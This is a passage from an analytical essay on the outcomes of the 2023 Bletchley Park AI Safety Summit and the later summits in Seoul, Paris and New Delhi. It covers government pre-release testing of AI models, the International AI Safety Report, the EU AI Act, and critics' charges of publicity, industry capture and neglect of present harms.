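Leahy also responded to people who wanted firmer commitments, telling Perrigo that such meetings are where "the groundwork gets laid", not where policy gets made. Ciaran Martin argued similarly in the University of Oxford's collection that the alternative to this summit was no summit, not a better one. Sunak had given a further reason in a speech the week before the summit, when he asked how governments could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand.

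These are fair points, but defenders of almost any inconclusive meeting could make them, so it helps that some commentators said in advance what would count as success. Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford, set a demanding standard. She said the summit would succeed if it led to an adequate and binding international agreement, and fail if it left only nice photos and "a toothless and vague declaration". Three summits later, the series has produced no binding agreement. The Council of Europe did complete a treaty on AI in 2024, but its members were already negotiating it when governments met at Bletchley.

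Ó hÉigeartaigh was less demanding, and hoped the next summit would bring agreement on international standards and monitoring. At that summit, in Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish plans for handling severe risks by the Paris summit in February 2025. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the ITU, the United Nations' telecommunications agency, cites a civil society tracker which found that six companies had fully met their commitments by the deadline, four had partly met them and six had fallen short. This supports Trager's doubts about voluntary regulation, especially since much of what the companies had promised was to publish a document.

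The political groundwork had weakened by the Paris summit. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from the British defence and security think tank RUSI, describes discussion of risk as "not so much deprioritised as excised". Participating organisations had to use hotels around the city to present their work on security threats. Mowshowitz, who had been hopeful about future summits in 2023, looked back on Bletchley in *The Paris AI Anti-Safety Summit* (2025) and concluded, "that dream seems to be dead".

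### What happened to the promise of early access

Sunak's main announcement on the second day was that AI companies would let governments test new models before release. Ian Hogarth, who led the British government's Frontier AI Taskforce, called this "huge". Mowshowitz thought the testing statement was "highly content-free".

Part of the promise dated from June 2023, when, as Perrigo pointed out, Sunak announced that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic would give Britain "early or priority access" to their models. Sunak did not explain how the new agreement differed, if it did. Hogarth's progress report, published just before the summit, described his team as still working with the companies to secure the access they had promised in June.

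The June promise came from three companies and concerned only Britain, while the testing statement involved more companies and other governments. By then, Britain was also turning Hogarth's temporary taskforce into a permanent institute that could do the testing.

But the agreement left out most of what a tester would need to know. Sunak did not tell reporters whether governments would receive a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, or could only send it questions through the usual interface. The testing statement does not cover how long before release the tests would start or what would happen if testers found something dangerous. In the UK government's published version, the companies recognise the importance of collaborating on tests but do not explicitly promise access. The clearer promise, that companies would support independent testing of their next models, appears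 only in the Chair's Summary, which the British government wrote.

At least one expert thought the agreement was much stronger than it was. Felipe Thomaz, who teaches marketing at Oxford, wrote that Sunak's announcement and Biden's executive order required companies to get government approval before releasing a product, which neither did. He warned that such a requirement would shut out small competitors.

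The first results were poor. In spring 2024 Politico reported that OpenAI and Meta were about to release new models without giving the British institute access to them. Anthropic had released its latest models that March without letting the institute test them first. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, called pre-deployment testing "a nice idea but very difficult to implement".

Access then improved. In late 2024 the British and American institutes published results from their joint pre-release tests of OpenAI's o1 and a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025), a history of British AI regulation, quotes Clark praising the British institute for moving as quickly as a start-up and running large-scale tests as soon as it had access. It also notes that the institute's £100 million budget was far larger than those of its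 American and European counterparts.

The British institute, which the government renamed the AI Security Institute in 2025, has since tested much more dangerous models. In 2026 it evaluated Anthropic's Claude Mythos. According to PauseAI, the institute judged the model's hacking abilities unprecedented, and Mythos was the first model to complete its 32-step simulated attack on a company network. Rogoyski had feared in 2023 that AI would have moved on by the time the institutes knew what they were doing. The British institute has kept up better than he feared, but it still depends on the companies' goodwill for access to their models.

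### What happened to the scientific report

Bengio's report, later named the International AI Safety Report, did better than the declaration. His team published an interim version in time for the Seoul summit in May 2024, the first full edition in January 2025 and a second in February 2026. The team thus met Trager's condition that it work faster than the IPCC, whose full assessments take several years each.

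The report has been less successful at holding politicians' attention. The first full edition came out just before the Paris summit, where discussion of it was "relegated to a back room", according to RUSI. The report has given governments better information, but the declaration does not oblige them to respond to the findings. A shared account of the evidence was probably the most that China and the United States would both support.

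### Binding law in Britain and the European Union

Cristianini was right to suggest on the summit's first day that the most concrete steps might come from the EU's AI Act. The EU passed the Act in March 2024, and it came into force that August. It places duties on developers of general-purpose models that could pose large-scale risks, and legislators initially defined these models by the amount of computation used to train them. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate such models, restrict their sale and fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026). Bletchley had little to do with this, because the European Parliament had already added general-purpose systems to its version of the law in June 2023.

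Britain moved more slowly towards binding rules. Peter Kyle, Labour's technology spokesman, responded to the declaration by demanding binding requirements for companies that build powerful AI, and mocked Sunak as an "inaction man". In February 2024 Sunak's government accepted that every country would eventually want mandatory rules for the most capable models, but did not propose any. Labour promised such rules in its manifesto, won the election that July and made Kyle technology secretary. Ritchie and colleagues found that a year after the election it had still not introduced them, and suggested it may have feared losing American investment. In office Kyle spoke of needing "humility" and "statecraft" in dealing with companies that spent more on innovation than the British state.

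The declaration did not stop Britain from legislating. A binding text might have put more pressure on Kyle and his colleagues, but legal force alone does not guarantee that a policy will last. Biden's executive order was binding, but it lasted less than 15 months. The British institute, which has no legal force behind it, survived a change of government and was still testing new models in 2026.

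## Was the summit publicity, and whom and what did it leave out?

Some critics would have disliked the summit even if its texts had been binding. They thought Sunak had staged it for publicity, let large technology companies dominate it, and focused on remote dangers to avoid dealing with the damage AI was already doing. The complaint about publicity is largely fair, but the showmanship hardly affected the results. The complaint about present harms matters most. Later summits tested it by widening the agenda, and many of the people who had wanted this in 2023 were unhappy with the result.

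### The Musk interview and the press room

Sunak interviewed Elon Musk on stage on the evening of 2 November, after the summit had ended. According to the technology news site UKTN, they talked about James Cameron's films and Musk's prediction that eventually nobody will need to work. UKTN wrote that the interview gave a significant event "a bizarre hue of celebrity circus".

In the University of Oxford's collection, Carissa Véliz also called the interview "bizarre" and a mistake. She objected that Sunak gave prominence to technology executives, whose financial interests disqualify them from regulating themselves. Lulu Shi, who lectures in Oxford's education department, approved of Sunak's remark that AI companies should not "mark their own homework", but the interview made her doubt that his government was willing to keep its distance from them. No government agreed to anything during the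 interview, so it is better evidence of Sunak's judgement than of the summit's results.

Reporters had a more practical complaint, which was that officials kept them in a media centre in a separate building and offered a few short interviews and off-the-record briefings. Anyone who left the room without permission and a government chaperone risked being challenged by security staff or the police. UKTN reported that one prominent journalist compared the arrangements to an event run by the Chinese state. Diplomats often meet in private, but here the host government wrote the main record of a meeting at which AI companies were being asked to be more open.

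Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging app Signal, objected to the choice of Bletchley Park. She told Perrigo that successive governments had used its "mythology" to justify surveillance, and that Sunak's government was now using "the glow of the past" to make its courtship of American AI companies look better. Perrigo added that the codebreaking agency based there later became GCHQ, which ran mass surveillance programmes with its American counterpart. Ciaran Martin, in his article for the Blavatnik School of Government, instead thought this history offered a good model for AI, because Turing spent most of his government career protecting Britain's own systems.

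Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned in a piece published by the University of Cambridge that the summit "risks being a flashy spectacle for a government on the wane", but he also hoped that it had laid a foundation for safe AI. Julian David, who runs the trade association techUK and took part in several roundtables, praised the summit in Computer Weekly's *AI Safety Summit review*, but said it would not be enough to hold "a showpiece every six months".

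Martin's main defence was that if Britain had not hosted the summit, nobody would have. He compared AI to the early internet, whose designers did not plan for malicious users, and argued that daily cyberattacks are the result. He also thought Bletchley was more of a conference, and that calling it a "summit" had raised false expectations because Europeans associate the word with leaders haggling over a binding text until 4am.

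This is a good reply to anyone who thought the meeting should not have happened, but a poor one to Véliz, because Sunak could have held the same summit without interviewing Musk. Martin himself called the interview "silly".

### The open letter and the charge of industry capture

On 30 October, two days before the summit, unions, campaigners and academics sent Sunak an open letter calling the summit a "missed opportunity". The Trades Union Congress (TUC), which represents most British unions, coordinated the letter with two campaign groups, Connected by Data and the Open Rights Group. The press release *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”* (Cantwell-Corn, 2023) reports more than 100 signatories, describing them first as organisations, experts and campaigners, and later as organisations only. The first description is safer, because some individuals signed, including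 Neil Lawrence, a professor of machine learning at Cambridge. The organisations included Amnesty International, Mozilla, the American union federation AFL-CIO and the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies.

In the letter, which the TUC published in full, the signatories wrote that the summit had marginalised the "communities and workers most affected by AI". They called it a closed event that focused too much on speculation about systems "built by the very same corporations who now seek to shape the rules". Their examples of present harms included algorithms that sack workers, lenders that profile people by postcode, biometric surveillance and discredited methods of predicting crime. They wanted the people affected to have an "equal seat at the table", but proposed no particular law.

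The letter was widely covered. Its organisers' own list, *AI Summit Open Letter media appearances* (2023), has 49 entries covering about a week, including the BBC's main evening news. Many people therefore heard that the summit had left out the wrong people before they heard what governments had agreed there. Three weeks later Juan Grigera, who studies international development, repeated the letter almost word for word in the King's College London collection, so his comment shows support for the letter but is not a separate assessment of the summit's results.

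AI Now signed the letter and attended the summit. Amba Kak, its executive director, told Perrigo that there had been "a complete industry capture of this conversation". She argued that a few technology companies were already gaining power, and that new regulation would entrench them further if they set the tone.

Vidushi Marda, a Bangalore-based delegate from the non-profit REAL ML, asked why the civil society groups at a global meeting were mostly American and British. She added that most of the important decisions were "pretty opaque to us, even though we are in the room". Her second point is harder to answer than the complaints about invitations, because inviting more people would not have made the decisions less opaque.

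Critics also pointed to other groups that were left out. Ekaterina Almasque, a venture capitalist at OpenOcean, complained in The Next Web (2023) that the summit had shut out start-ups. Mari Sako, a management professor at Oxford, noted that professional associations, which help set a field's informal rules, were missing. Ó hÉigeartaigh pointed out that most of the world was absent and warned against letting a "club of wealthy countries" develop AI while everyone else lives with the consequences. These groups would not all have wanted the same things from the summit. Unions wanted protection from AI at work, while investors worried about rules that would suit only large companies.

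Some evidence supports Kak's charge. On the eve of the summit, Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, said at a reception at Google DeepMind's headquarters that the biggest risk was "missing out" on AI's benefits. UKTN found that half of the industry representatives at the summit came from the United States, more than twice as many as from Britain.

But the companies did not all want the same thing. According to Martin, Meta sent its chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, and its head of global affairs, Nick Clegg, to promote an optimistic view of AI. This weakens the argument Abeba Birhane, an adviser at the Mozilla Foundation, made the day before the summit, that the people developing AI were behind the talk of extinction. Some of them were, but academics such as Stuart Russell were among the most worried. The summit also produced no regulation that could have protected large companies from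 smaller ones. Kak was right that the government was listening to these companies, but her fear about entrenchment was a prediction about later laws.

Martin conceded that not all the right people were there ("of course not") and that governments must avoid capture by the largest companies. He thought Britain had managed this "reasonably well", since it could not make progress without the companies that were investing billions in the technology.

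### Present harms against extreme risks

The Ada Lovelace Institute had opposed the summit's narrow scope for weeks. Just before the summit, Michael Birtwistle, an associate director at the institute, argued in the Science Media Centre's first collection that if AI was going to transform society, as the government said, it needed the kind of governance that other equally important systems have. He said the government should start now instead of repeating that it would not "rush to regulate". More than a decade of research had already documented AI's effects and how to manage them. He wanted governments to publish roadmaps to regulation and, until then, to get detailed commitments from companies on all harms, including those from older systems.

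The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Post-Summit civil society communique* (2023), signed by seven organisations and five individuals, developed this into a list of demands. The signatories wanted governments to enforce existing laws first and then add new ones where needed. They wanted the new laws to require independent testing at every stage of an AI system's development and use, make somebody legally liable when things go wrong, and let regulators punish offenders. They pointed to medicine, cars and aircraft as industries where safety rules had helped innovation.

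They also had three requests for any new institutes that came out of the summit:

- Researchers should study AI where people use it as well as in the laboratory, and should ask whether a task needs AI in the first place.
- Research meant to guide policy should be independent of industry, with regulators and researchers setting the terms of access to companies' systems.
- Governments should not wait for more research before requiring transparency and testing.

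Like Sunak, the signatories said that companies should not mark their own homework. Sunak relied on a voluntary agreement that let governments test models, while the signatories wanted a legal duty. They also demanded testing at all stages, which was stricter on frontier AI than anything governments agreed that week.

This helps explain why the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank that works on extreme risks, signed alongside AI Now and the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI. The signatories argued that the laws and institutions needed for today's problems were "critical groundwork" for tomorrow's. They did not dismiss extreme risks, so somebody worried about catastrophe can easily agree with them. Ó hÉigeartaigh likewise wrote in the Science Media Centre's second collection that attention to frontier AI must not detract from work on harms to vulnerable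 people.

Brent Mittelstadt, director of research at the Oxford Internet Institute, thought the summit's achievements felt like "a step in the wrong direction". He argued that researchers had spent a decade developing technical and legal remedies for the risks of existing AI, and that the summit was in effect ignoring that work by concentrating on frontier AI. He warned governments not to use frontier AI as an excuse for failing to regulate well-established harms.

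Sunak had said it was hard to regulate something you do not fully understand. Mercedes Bunz of King's College London pointed out that British public bodies were already using AI in policing, welfare, social housing and immigration, often with little transparency. This is a good objection to Sunak's reason for delay, but a weaker one to the summit's agenda, because Britain could regulate its own police without the agreement of 27 other countries.

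The biosecurity researcher Nicole Wheeler defended the agenda on similar grounds. The summit could not cover everything in two days, so she thought it was right to focus on problems that had emerged suddenly, received little attention and needed international action. She accepted that AI was already causing widespread harm and that attempts to fix this had fallen short. But she argued that harms on the scale the summit was considering "can't be addressed after they have occurred".

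Wheeler had a stake in the agenda, since she had helped prepare a report on AI and biology for release alongside the summit, but her argument holds regardless. She also shared a concern with critics. The government had shifted its focus from "foundation models", a broad term for general-purpose systems trained on large amounts of data, to frontier models, and she thought this would make it harder to regulate harmful models already in use.

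Computer Weekly reported that Sunak gave his own reason before the summit. He said people did not need to lose sleep over existential risk "right now", but that the consequences would be very serious if it materialised.

The best argument against spending so much effort on extreme risks came from Martin, who was defending the summit. He recalled that governments had once prepared for a "Cyber 9/11" that never came, while paying less attention to the ordinary software flaws that let criminals and foreign states steal data and disrupt public services every day. His example shows that officials can waste limited time on the wrong catastrophe, but not that AI's extreme risks are equally unlikely. Chatham House's *Do AI summits work?* (2026) notes that scientists have since warned of growing real-world evidence for severe risks, including cyberattacks and help with biological weapons.

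Kak conceded that the summit had improved. She told Perrigo that the organisers seemed to have added nearer-term risks to the agenda late, and she welcomed this. She thought the declaration's main lesson was that governments need to deal with near-term risks, and that these are "not disconnected from the long-term".

### How experts read the declaration in opposite ways

Experts disagreed about how much the summit focused on extreme risks. Aldo Faisal welcomed the declaration's shift away from "science fiction inspired existential risks" towards practical regulation. Rashik Parmar, who runs BCS, the professional body for IT, was pleased that it dealt with current problems, especially disinformation. But Anthony Cohn thought it focused more on distant risks from human-level AI than on urgent ones such as bias and faked election material. Elena Simperl was worried by its continued emphasis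 on frontier models.

All four commented on the same text but gave weight to different parts of it. The declaration opens with AI in general, including bias and privacy, while the work the governments set themselves is mostly about frontier AI. Faisal also compared it with the alarming talk of the previous months, and Simperl compared it with the full range of AI systems in use over the past ten years. Tasioulas noticed that the governments had stretched "safety" to cover "pretty much all values under the sun". He hoped this meant they had quietly accepted that a focus on existential risk was too narrow.

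Shi objected instead that the summit's "line of argument" still concentrated on long-term risks such as human extinction, and that this drew attention away from surveillance of already marginalised groups. She must have meant the speeches and debates, because the declaration does not mention extinction, an omission that ControlAI complained about.

### What happened when the agenda widened

None of the later summits kept "Safety" in its title, as The European's *Has Big Tech hijacked the AI summits?* points out. The Seoul summit of May 2024 stayed closest to Bletchley. Bengio's team presented its interim report, and more companies made safety promises, though the leaders also named innovation and inclusivity as goals.

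The French government changed direction in February 2025 with its AI Action Summit. Participants came from more than 100 countries, according to the official statement published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025). Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit* lists the statement's priorities, which included access to AI in poorer countries, market concentration, the environment and the effect on jobs. These were much closer to the open letter than anything at Bletchley. The summit also produced $400 million for Current AI, a new foundation for public-interest AI, and a coalition of 91 partners on AI's environmental effects, according to Research ICT Africa's *The India AI Impact Summit established an AI governance agenda* (2026).

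Some people thought the Paris summit had fixed the faults of Bletchley. An article on the website of eTrade for all, a UN-led trade initiative, called Paris a success that ended Bletchley's focus on risk and rebalanced the debate. Mike Bracken of the consultancy Public Digital told Computer Weekly that the new institutions and funds mattered far more than the Paris statement, and that the summit had recast AI as a public good.

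Gaia Marcus, director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, said the Paris statement failed to build on "the safety commitments of previous summits" and offered no tools for holding companies accountable. UKTN's *Paris AI summit declaration ‘not strong enough’ says Lovelace Institute* (2025) reported the same criticism before the statement was final. Marcus welcomed the environmental coalition, and also the foundation if it got enough support and stayed independent.

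In 2023 the Institute had asked for enforceable rules as well as a wider agenda, and Paris provided only the wider agenda. So it was consistent for the Institute to criticise Bletchley's safety agenda and later regret its loss. The Institute was still working on enforcement a year after Paris, when it organised a panel in New Delhi on an international agreement to enforce "red lines" for AI, according to the Indian group IT for Change.

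In 2025 RUSI published two critical commentaries on the Paris summit, both by outside authors whose views are not necessarily the think tank's. In one, Ó hÉigeartaigh described risk as "excised" from the discussions. He also noted that talk of current harms was "notably muted". In the other, *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, Siméon Campos and Chloé Touzet described banners in the main hall that read "AI Science, not Science Fiction" and complained that the programme left no room for companies to report on the safety plans they had promised in Seoul.

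Ó hÉigeartaigh's observation about current harms matters because many critics in 2023 had assumed that talk of catastrophe was crowding out action on them. The organisers of the Paris summit largely removed that talk, but much of the attention went to investment instead. President Macron announced €109 billion of private money for AI in France, and politicians complained about red tape. ARTICLE 19, a free-speech group that had signed the open letter, concluded in *AI Summit* that the summit paid "lip service to human rights" while turning towards deregulation.

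India's AI Impact Summit in February 2026 had an even broader agenda and was far more open. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* contrasts the closed event at Bletchley with India's, which admitted 300,000 people. The Centre for Communication Governance's *Multistakeholder promises and power gaps in global AI summits* credits India with putting the needs of the world's majority first. *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026), from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes a shift from "theoretical hazards" to spreading AI's benefits.

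Other signatories of the open letter disagreed. According to JURIST's *India AI Impact Summit draws criticism* (2026), Amnesty International said the New Delhi summit had secured no concrete commitments to stop governments and companies using AI in harmful ways. Amnesty's examples, including predictive policing and biometric surveillance, were similar to those in the 2023 letter. Mozilla's *Behind the Velvet Rope* divides those present into "the haves and the rest of us". Mozilla was happier about open-source AI, which it thought was treated as a security risk at Bletchley but recognised as vital in New Delhi.

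Wider access did not give campaigners much more influence either. In *The India AI Impact Summit 2026*, Deshmukh, Kak and colleagues (2026) observed that every host had kept the second day for closed talks between governments and industry, with hardly any civil society groups present. They wrote that the original vision of a safety summit had "diluted over time", and asked whether campaigners should still take part. They gave Bletchley some credit, because its emphasis on existential risk had provoked a heated debate about existing harms.

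During the New Delhi summit, the British foreign-affairs think tank Chatham House wrote that the event had too many participants and agendas to make real progress on international rules. The think tank repeated Martin's argument that an imperfect summit is better than none, but recommended working out solutions in smaller meetings first. Campos and Touzet suggested splitting future summits into two tracks, one for frontier AI and one for AI in the public interest. Ó hÉigeartaigh also wanted a separate process for security risks, because he expected a single agenda to increase tensions between the two camps and weaken the results for both.

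These proposals resemble the British government's original plan, which kept the summit narrow and left other harms to other forums. Separate meetings would give each problem more time, but they would satisfy the signatories of the open letter only if governments used the meetings on those other harms to regulate.
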